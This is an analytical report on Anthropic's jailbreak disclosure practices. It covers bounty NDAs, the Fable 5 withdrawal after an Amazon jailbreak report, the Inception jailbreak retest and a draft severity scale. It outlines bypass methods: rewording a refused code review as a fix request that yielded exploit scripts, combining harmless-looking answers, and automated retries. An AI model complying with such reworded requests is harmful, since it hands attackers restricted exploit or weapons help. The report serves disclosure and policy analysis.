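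Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers is more flattering. It mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first generation, the one from the public demo, although by then private testers had found four more in classifiers of the same general design and the government testers had found others. The summary does describe both kinds of weakness, so Anthropic did not hide the problem, but it leaves out how often testers had succeeded, which a customer would need to know to judge the older system.

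### The objections to NDAs and private grading

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no good way to report them. They objected to broad NDAs, to rubrics that participants can't see, and to developers grading the attacks on their own products. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation has tested Anthropic's classifiers, so both have relevant experience and would benefit from better terms.

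Their most serious charge is that an NDA can hide a flaw indefinitely. In ordinary coordinated disclosure the embargo ends, and the finder can usually warn other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic's biological programme sets no date after which a participant may speak. If his jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, he needs Anthropic's permission to tell that competitor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a blunter objection from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asked why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially with no guarantee of payment. Her objection is stronger for jailbreaks that work on a model anyone can use than for tests of something confidential, such as an unreleased classifier, which Anthropic can reasonably ask testers to keep secret. Someone who finds a jailbreak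 in a public model could have discovered it without confidential help, and signs away the right to discuss it mainly for permission to test and a chance of being paid.

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports from people outside its bounties, so the critics went too far in claiming that these people have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) provides a form for universal biological jailbreaks and does not require finders to join the bounty. Anthropic's software bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks of any kind.

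These channels are still much weaker than the one for software bugs. A researcher who reports a bug can expect an acknowledgement within three business days and a promise that Anthropic won't take legal action over good-faith research. The bug-reporting policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one gets either benefit. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed one researcher's complaint that the company was not answering emails about jailbreaks. The complaint is unconfirmed, but without a promised response time, a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether Anthropic has ignored the report or is still working on it.

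The complaint about unseen rubrics is partly right. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants the rubrics for earlier questions and published the general standard, which was half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But Anthropic keeps the current rubric internal and reserves the sole right to decide which jailbreaks qualify. The terms don't let finders appeal to anyone outside the company.

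Publishing the complete rubric would be a bad solution for weapons questions. A rubric lists the information a good answer must contain, so it could itself help someone make a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for criteria detailed enough for an expert to apply, but some of that detail may be too dangerous to publish. Their other suggestion avoids this problem, because an independent expert could see the full rubric in confidence and hear appeals, while the developer published how often it had overruled the expert.

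They also argued, rightly, that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. Gleave's organisation has found that developers listen to its reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. But its account covers several developers and includes no case in which Anthropic marked down a finding unfairly. Anthropic has also published embarrassing results, including the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. An independent appeal would be worth having even if Anthropic grades every report honestly, because outsiders currently have to take its word for that.

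### How much secrecy weapons jailbreaks need

There is a good case for keeping some of this information secret permanently. The details of a software bug are mostly harmless once everyone has installed the fix, but instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after Anthropic blocks the jailbreak that produced them. The test questions are sensitive too, since they may show which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

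The prompts can also remain dangerous after a fix. They may still work on another developer's model, and an attacker could use them to develop new jailbreaks, as the government testers did when their automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic therefore has a sound reason to include fixed jailbreaks in its NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this, and the narrower NDA they propose would still cover harmful answers and full prompts.

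Silence about everything else is harder to justify. Under the proposal, a finder could describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Anthropic has already published such descriptions of jailbreaks found in private tests and evidently judged them safe to publish, so a finder who gave the same amount of detail would add little danger.

A finder might misjudge what is safe to publish. Anthropic knows about other unfixed weaknesses and may see that a harmless-looking remark would lead attackers to one of them. That is a reason for Anthropic to check a draft before publication, but it doesn't require a veto with no time limit, which would also let the company block a report for being embarrassing.

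Anthropic can keep a jailbreak from the public without keeping it from other developers or governments. It can pass on a report itself, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, but the finder cannot make sure that it does, and Mistral and DeepSeek are not members. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI its own records of known vulnerabilities, so it evidently trusts some officials with such information. An exception allowing finders to tell affected developers and suitable government bodies would protect more people without putting the method online.

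Anthropic's policy for flaws in other people's software makes the open-ended NDA harder to defend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It argued that fixes are no longer limited to human speed and that someone else is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Other people can rediscover jailbreaks too. If bounty participants could completely break the older classifiers with a few days' work, a capable attacker probably could too.

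The comparison has limits, because publishing a working biological jailbreak to punish a slow developer would be reckless. But after a fixed period, the finder could be free to announce that a serious jailbreak exists, when they reported it and whether the developer has fixed it. Google Project Zero already publishes notices of new bug reports without technical details. A similar notice for jailbreaks would put some pressure on the developer and give attackers little information, since Anthropic admits that no model is perfectly resistant.

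Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports this view, since the programme followed the US government's restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic said were lifted on 30 June 2026. But Anthropic may simply have reused the terms from its software bounty policy, which had nearly the same rules by 7 May, before the dispute began.

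The harms also differ, because defenders can often patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer. That justifies keeping prompts and answers more secret in biological cases. It doesn't explain why a finder may warn OpenAI about a cyber jailbreak that affects OpenAI's models but needs Anthropic's permission to warn it about a biological one, where a delay could do more harm.

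## Responding to jailbreaks reported by others

Anthropic sets the terms of its own bounties, but it has much less control when someone posts a jailbreak online, sends it to a coordinator or takes it to the government. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers for nearly three weeks. Earlier, in April 2025, CERT/CC made public a jailbreak called Inception. The man who found it claimed in late 2026 that it still worked on Claude and that Anthropic was not answering him.

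### From release to withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A user who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have a tool roughly equivalent to Mythos 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

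Outsiders claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards almost at once. The bug-bounty operator 0DIN counted 11 working bypasses on the model's first day, down from 130 and then 91 for earlier Claude models (*One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*). 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks, and the count doesn't show how much harm any of them could do. But the drop fits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was harder to break than earlier models.

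The best-known claim came from Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who had also taken part in the 2025 demo. On 11 June the security site GBHackers reported that Pliny had got Fable 5 to produce material useful for exploiting software flaws, according to ITmedia's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026). Anthropic did not mention Pliny in its two main posts about the affair, but it implicitly rejected the claim. On 12 June it wrote that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and on 30 June it classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

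Anthropic and Pliny may have been describing the same answers. Pliny worked partly by combining answers that each looked harmless, so a judge who assessed each one separately would find little wrong, while Pliny was counting the combined result. Anthropic published no analysis of Pliny's results in either post, and its first denial covered only jailbreaks "disclosed to us", which might not include one that someone posted online without reporting it to Anthropic.

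At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the day after the GBHackers report, Anthropic received a government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute and found that it stopped answering at 9:59pm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls on advanced AI.

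Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about "significant progress", according to *Fables return and fallout*. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

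### Who heard about the Amazon report first

The public record does not show whether Amazon warned Anthropic before the government learned of the finding. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware of" the report. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cites an Axios report that the tip came from Amazon and other technology companies. Neither account dates the tip or mentions an earlier message to Anthropic.

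The directive gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained in its first statement that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By the time it published that statement, the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and checked that other models could match the results. Willison was quoting the statement by 9:01pm, so Anthropic either did this work in less than four hours or had seen the material before the directive arrived. The tests were probably simple, so either is possible.

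In the version that Willison copied that evening, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive", which suggests that the government had not confirmed which document it was relying on.

The public was the last to learn of the jailbreak, through Anthropic's statement on the evening of 12 June, which did not mention Amazon. The press reported Amazon's involvement within days, and Anthropic confirmed it on 30 June.

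Whether Amazon told Anthropic first matters for judging both companies. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, AWS, so it presumably knew whom to contact. If its researchers went to the government first, they gave Anthropic no chance to fix the flaw before losing its product. But they may have told Anthropic and heard that the finding was minor. In that case, going to the government looks more like what a finder does when a vendor won't act. This is possible, since Anthropic acknowledged in its statement that it had received some reports it considered benign or minor.

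Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Atlantic that Anthropic had given her a copy of the report and was not paying her. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, she believes she is the only external expert to have seen it. Her account is the best independent evidence of what the researchers did, although Anthropic chose her to read it.

In her description, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs.

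### What changed between Anthropic's two accounts

On 12 June, Anthropic was mainly arguing against the withdrawal, and it promised more details within 24 hours. The full account followed 18 days later, after the company had gone through the evidence with officials and Amazon. Much of it still rests on Anthropic's word:

| | 12 June | 30 June | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Fable 5 did | Found a few minor flaws that were already known | Found a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one | Moussouris describes flaw-fixing and test scripts |
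| Weaker models | GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws | Several models found the same flaws, and every model tested wrote the same exploit code | None for these tests |
| Repair | None mentioned | A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the figure is Anthropic's |
| Cost to users | Many already thought the safeguards too broad | The classifier flags harmless coding requests more often | None |

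The exploit code is the most important addition. Readers of only the first statement would have thought that Fable 5 had found and fixed some bugs. A script may test a repair by attempting the attack, so Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same output. But such a script can also be a starting point for a real attack, so the government had more reason for concern than the first statement suggested.

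Anthropic's main defence was that attackers gained nothing from the technique. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. For the exploit code, the company named eight models that produced the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, someone who wanted this output could have got it from another model without a jailbreak.

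Tests on known and planted flaws don't show what the technique could do on harder code. Such flaws may be easy enough for a weak model to find, in which case the tests can't distinguish it from a strong one. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. If Fable 5 found them in response to the same request, the jailbreak would have unlocked the ability that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos, but reported no test of this kind.

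The company also conceded that there had been a bypass, but called it a borderline case that reached into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a jailbreak, arguing that fixing code is ordinary defensive work. She is right about the value of that work, but this was still a jailbreak in the usual sense, if a mild one, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same job when the researchers reworded it.

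To close the gap, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, and Anthropic did not give the number of test cases or the results for reworded versions. An attacker could keep repeating the original technique, but Anthropic had already said that the few answers that get through lack the necessary detail. Nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence for or against that claim.

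The classifier may also do little to keep the information from an attacker. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the information was harmless, but it means the repair mostly enforces a boundary around Fable 5 that the government wanted enforced.

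In mid-June, Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. Two weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interfered more often with routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how often, although in 2025 it had measured the extra refusals caused by its Constitutional Classifiers to a hundredth of a percentage point. Without a rate, customers can't tell whether the interference is minor or serious enough to justify using another model.

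The strongest outside support comes from CAISI, but only through Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that the agency's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. If the agency thought the old safeguards were that strong too, its opinion undercuts the directive, which is awkward because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

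In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement supports the claim of a joint review, but not the 99% figure or the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic wrote that Amazon had helped review the evidence, but did not say whether Amazon agreed that its finding was minor.

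### The government's complaint and the experts' reply

Officials made most of their case to reporters anonymously. On 2 June President Trump had issued an executive order that called for voluntary government oversight of powerful AI models and a clearinghouse to deal with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic welcomed the idea but released Fable 5 a week later, before the clearinghouse existed. According to The Decoder, officials saw this as disregard for the order. One of them complained that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork", and also accused Anthropic of knowing beforehand that a jailbreak could happen.

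A government might reasonably want its experts to finish their work before hundreds of millions of people can use Fable 5. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it described the underlying model as the best in the world at breaking into software. Withdrawing the model after a dangerous technique becomes public may be too late.

But the order was voluntary, and Anthropic had already let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Every developer knows that jailbreaks are possible, so knowing this can't be a special fault of Anthropic's. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The directive gave no specific reason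 and fell well short of that standard.

Part of the dispute was about how Anthropic had dealt with the administration. Willison quotes an Axios source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, in Hindustan Times, reports that some officials wanted Anthropic to admit it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better, according to people familiar with the talks. The post of 30 June contains no such admission. The two sides had also fought earlier in the year over the military's use of Claude, and that fight led to several lawsuits.

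Anthropic sent Nicholas Carlini, one of its researchers, to Washington to explain the safeguards. He was a credible choice because he had urged colleagues in March not to release Mythos yet. He was now part of a team arguing that releasing Fable 5 with its safeguards was better than withholding it.

Over 100 security experts and technology executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories included Moussouris and Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor. They argued that other models could find flaws too, that the controls took good tools away from defenders, and that freely downloadable Chinese models were only months behind. In a similar argument about incentives, Moussouris said attackers could switch to foreign models the controls didn't cover.

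The experts were persuasive about the reported technique, which seems to have produced nothing unusual. Their argument that Anthropic's models had no unique ability to find flaws was weaker. Anthropic claims the opposite about Mythos 5, and the experts' complaint in the letter that defenders were losing the best tools only makes sense if those tools were better than the alternatives. Someone could think the recall was a mistake and still worry about what a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would release.

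### What Anthropic promised afterwards

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic set out what it would do when the next report arrived:

- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate parts of the government.
- It will give the government the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.
- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners earlier access to the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with the testers.
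- It is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic also promised to share its reports on malicious users with the government before publishing them, take part in the new clearinghouse and provide computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened the unpaid reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks.

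The promise to notify the government fills a gap that the June dispute exposed. Officials are less likely to rely on a competitor's tip if they hear from Anthropic first, with an assessment and a plan for repair. Independent testing of the new safeguards would help even more, because someone other than Anthropic could then check a claim like "over 99%", but the public would benefit only if the testers published their results.

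The promise lets Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are "significant" and sets no deadline for telling the government about them. As happened in June, a company can lose its product within hours of a report, which gives any developer a reason to rate a borderline finding as insignificant. A rule requiring notice of every confirmed jailbreak above a defined severity would leave less room for this, and an agreed scale would be the natural basis for that threshold.

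The commitments are also mainly to the government. Anthropic did not promise to tell customers when it finds a significant jailbreak, or to warn other developers whose models might share the flaw, although it had been calling for such warnings since 2023. It also did not promise to reply to finders within a set time, which may be the most important omission for a finder with no government contacts.

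### The Inception jailbreak

In April 2025, CERT/CC disclosed two industry-wide jailbreak techniques in advisory VU#667211, including a role-play jailbreak called Inception. Anthropic had 50 days to respond privately before publication, but CERT/CC received no statement from it.

In its advisory, CERT/CC did not name the vendors that had changed their services or describe a test of any repair. It last revised the advisory on 29 April 2025, four days after publication. A Claude customer reading it would learn that the model had been vulnerable, but not whether Anthropic had done anything about it.

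The finder later gave his account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in an article called *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. AInauten's summary, which has the same title, gives his name as Dave Kuszmar, though CERT/CC had spelled the surname "Kuzsmar". He reported several weaknesses that affected nearly all the major language models, and called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale safety research before society relies further on these systems.

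iGuRu.gr, a Greek technology site that links to the Spectrum article, gives more detail about Claude. Working with people at CERT, the researcher found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. Among them, the seven drew out recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. He reported the two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

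A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* dates the debut to 19 November 2026, so he ran the test in mid-November, about 19 months after CERT/CC's advisory. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered his messages about it. The company does not appear to have responded publicly to these claims.

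Nobody else has confirmed the finder's retest, and the claim that Anthropic marked the report "resolved" also comes from him. But he has a good record on the central point, since CERT/CC accepted his original report and credited him with it. Anthropic could also easily repeat the same prompts and publish the result.

If he is right, Anthropic's staff may have closed the report without fixing anything, or used "resolved" to mean that they had made a decision about it. Or they may have fixed the models in use at the time and then lost the fix when they trained new ones. Software companies guard against losing fixes by keeping tests for old bugs and running them on every new version. An AI developer can do the same with old jailbreak prompts, though it should run each one many times, because a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

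The finder thought that even the most basic blocklist would have caught his prompts. He is probably right about those exact prompts, but a blocklist would be a poor fix because an attacker could reword them. Still, if the original prompts kept working, it would mean that Anthropic had missed the easiest version of an attack it had known about for more than a year and a half.

The harm may be small, as CERT/CC's low severity rating suggests, and recipes for petrol bombs are not hard to find. Advice on uranium enrichment sounds more serious, but its danger depends on how accurate and detailed it was, and it's unclear whether Claude gave any in November. Anthropic could reasonably give a jailbreak like this low priority. It would then be more honest to mark the report "won't fix" or "low priority" than "resolved", because other people rely on that label to decide whether the problem still needs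 attention.

Anthropic treated the Amazon finding differently. Although it considered that finding minor too, within 18 days it had trained a new classifier, had the government test it and published a success rate. Fable 5's greater hacking ability justified some of the extra effort, but the company also had a product to get back on the market, and Kuszmar had no such leverage. By the time of his November test, Anthropic had promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports day and night. If his messages did go unanswered, either they did not reach one of those channels or the staff monitoring it were not expected to reply.

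## Grading how severe a jailbreak is

Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor, but the US government responded to it with export controls. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who read the report, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. She may well have been right, but the industry had no agreed scale for comparing the finding with the response. Anthropic acknowledged this on 30 June 2026, writing that developers had no standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first and governments had none for when to act.

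A grade helps a developer decide how fast to respond and whom to tell. It also gives a government grounds to demand more for a serious jailbreak than for a trivial one, such as withdrawing the model instead of repairing it. Without a grade, officials know only that someone has broken the safeguards, which is probably true of every model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how much harm the prompts that get through could do, so a developer still has to judge each one.

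So far, the only response Anthropic has tied to severity is its promise of immediate preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic did not set response times for less severe jailbreaks.

### The draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

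| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
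| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

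The highest score for capability gain is 4. A jailbreak scores lower if it produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. For discoverability, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also mentions techniques that testers can find with standard effort, which fall between the extremes.

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. For example, a jailbreak might help even an expert hacker but work only for someone very good at prompting.

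The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores and looks up the level for the total. With *G* for capability gain, *B* for breadth, *W* for ease of weaponization and *D* for discoverability, the rule is:

$$\text{initial level} = \begin{cases} \text{CJS-0} & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{level for } (G + B + W + D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

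Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

The grader may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; it exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch; or it becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

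Anthropic's examples cover both ends of the scale. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

Two of the axes could understate the danger. Anthropic's June outline gave jailbreaks that need many retries a low score for ease of weaponization. But in a best-of-N attack a program does the retrying, so thousands of attempts take little human effort. The July draft puts more weight on human effort and skill, which is better. The discoverability score is low while a trusted reporter keeps a jailbreak secret, even though someone else may find it independently. Anthropic cited the likelihood of rediscovery as a reason to publish many-shot jailbreaking, and the discoverability score should take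 it into account too.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used Java logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at different times.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would therefore give an attacker something new, and the grader would then score the other axes. Even if the technique found only this flaw and scored zero for breadth, the grader could raise the level because the flaw was new, critical and present in so much software.

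If a present-day model finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, although the same finding would have rated higher before the flaw was known. The level depends on the tools available at the time of grading, so it is meaningful only with a date.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding is also CJS-0, because weaker models matched Fable 5's results in the company's tests. If that is right, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't affect the rating.

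Breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability would have counted against Anthropic. The technique exposed several flaws, so its breadth was probably above zero. Axios reports that Anthropic officials reassured the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but a simple technique scores higher on the company's scale because attackers can find and use it more easily. The manual steps that Moussouris described would lower the score for ease of weaponization somewhat. Discoverability may have been low while the report was confidential, but within days the press had published the gist of the technique.

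A small disagreement over whether the capability gain is zero or one can therefore make a large difference to the level. If the other three scores add up to six, a gain of one brings the total to seven, but with a gain of zero those six points are not counted at all.

A critic who wanted a higher level could challenge the zero most directly by repeating Anthropic's tests and getting a different result, but that would require the code and prompts from Amazon's unpublished report. The critic could also show that the same technique lets Fable 5 find harder flaws that other widely available models miss. Anthropic would have to take this seriously because it says it aims to block that kind of "high-uplift" vulnerability finding.

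The critic could also argue that Fable 5 saves experts time. Anthropic reported that other models could find the same flaws, but it didn't report how quickly or reliably. If Fable 5 found them much faster, or with far fewer false alarms, it might still give an attacker an advantage.

The exploit code fits badly with Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In July, the company listed fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use, and exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. The researchers' request to fix code was therefore close to something Anthropic wants to allow, but the exploit code arguably was not. The exploit code doesn't change the CJS level, though, because an attacker gains nothing from Fable 5 if the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the same code.

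*Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, argues that a bypass matters even when other models give similar output, because a safeguard has failed in at least one tested condition. That is correct, but CJS measures what the attacker gains, not whether the safeguard worked. A developer should record the failure separately, since the same gap might later let through something worse.

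Moussouris had predicted, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She meant this as a defense of Fable 5, but one of Anthropic's reasons for assigning a higher severity level is that a jailbreak exposes a fundamental ability that is hard to patch. The new classifier weakens the case for a higher level, since it blocked the reported technique within weeks. It is also unclear whether a grader may raise the level once a capability gain of zero has ended the scoring.

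### How CVSS differs

CVSS mainly measures how an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. The React flaw scored 10.0 because an attacker could run code on a server over the internet without logging in. Such scores don't change when other tools improve. Log4Shell also has a base score of 10.0, and it kept that score after scanners learned to detect it, because the flaw is still as dangerous on an unpatched server. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing to what those scanners can do.

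Resilient Cyber criticises CVSS for ignoring whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. This is fair of the base score but not of CVSS as a whole, which has an additional input for exploit maturity. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ5* describes three levels of maturity, the highest being for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Many organisations used only the base score. The US government relied on it to set patching deadlines until its cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced that approach with SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method for deciding how to respond to a flaw based on its context. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to need context too, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken model that controls a company's systems pose very different risks. Context matters most when an attacker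 hijacks someone else's model, and less when someone uses their own Claude account to get hacking advice, because that person needs only the answer.

Analysts who assign CVSS scores, whether for the vendor or someone else, normally publish the choices behind each score. The formula is also public, so an outsider who disagrees can see which choice to dispute. Anthropic has published the CJS rubric too, but to check a score, an outsider also needs the jailbreak, the model's answers and the results from other models. A developer will often have good reason to keep the jailbreak and the answers secret, but it could still publish the four scores and name the tools it used for comparison.

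The bug-bounty operator 0DIN has a score that is easier to recalculate, called JEF. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *BM* the share of tested models it affects, and *RT* the share of tested subjects on which it works. *FD* reflects how much of the forbidden content the model produces. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that affects every tested model from every vendor, with *RT* and *FD* both at 0.5, scores 7.0. With the same *RT* and *FD*, a jailbreak that affects only one of 31 models, and so one of five vendors, scores about 3.5.

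A jailbreak that works on many models therefore gets a higher JEF score, but it might get a lower CJS score, because the CJS grader compares the jailbroken model with other available tools. Anthropic doesn't say whether those tools include other jailbroken models. If they do, two developers whose models share a flaw could each point to the other's model and report a capability gain of zero. The scale would then understate the severity of jailbreaks like Inception, which matter mainly because they affect the whole industry.

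### When developers grade themselves

A developer has an incentive to grade its own jailbreaks low. The rule against lowering the initial level only partly guards against this, because it applies after the developer has chosen the four scores. If Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain, the initial level is already low, so Anthropic has no need to lower it.

Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It would prefer the scale to be owned by a standards body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader score for AI flaws called AIVSS. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in this advice. AI developers are also involved in AIVSS, whose founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as from NIST and the National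 Security Agency.

Amazon's part in drafting CJS provides some independence, since its researchers produced the finding that embarrassed Anthropic. But Amazon also sells Claude, so a scale that makes withdrawals rare would suit it as well as Anthropic. AWS announced Fable 5's return to its Bedrock service in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, and wrote there that customers want new models as quickly as possible.

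Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside clearinghouse to grade reports on one rubric, with help from specialists, and to publish the number and severity of the jailbreaks it receives. They cite FLARE-AI as an early step. University researchers released this tool in July 2026, and it sends reports to CERT/CC.

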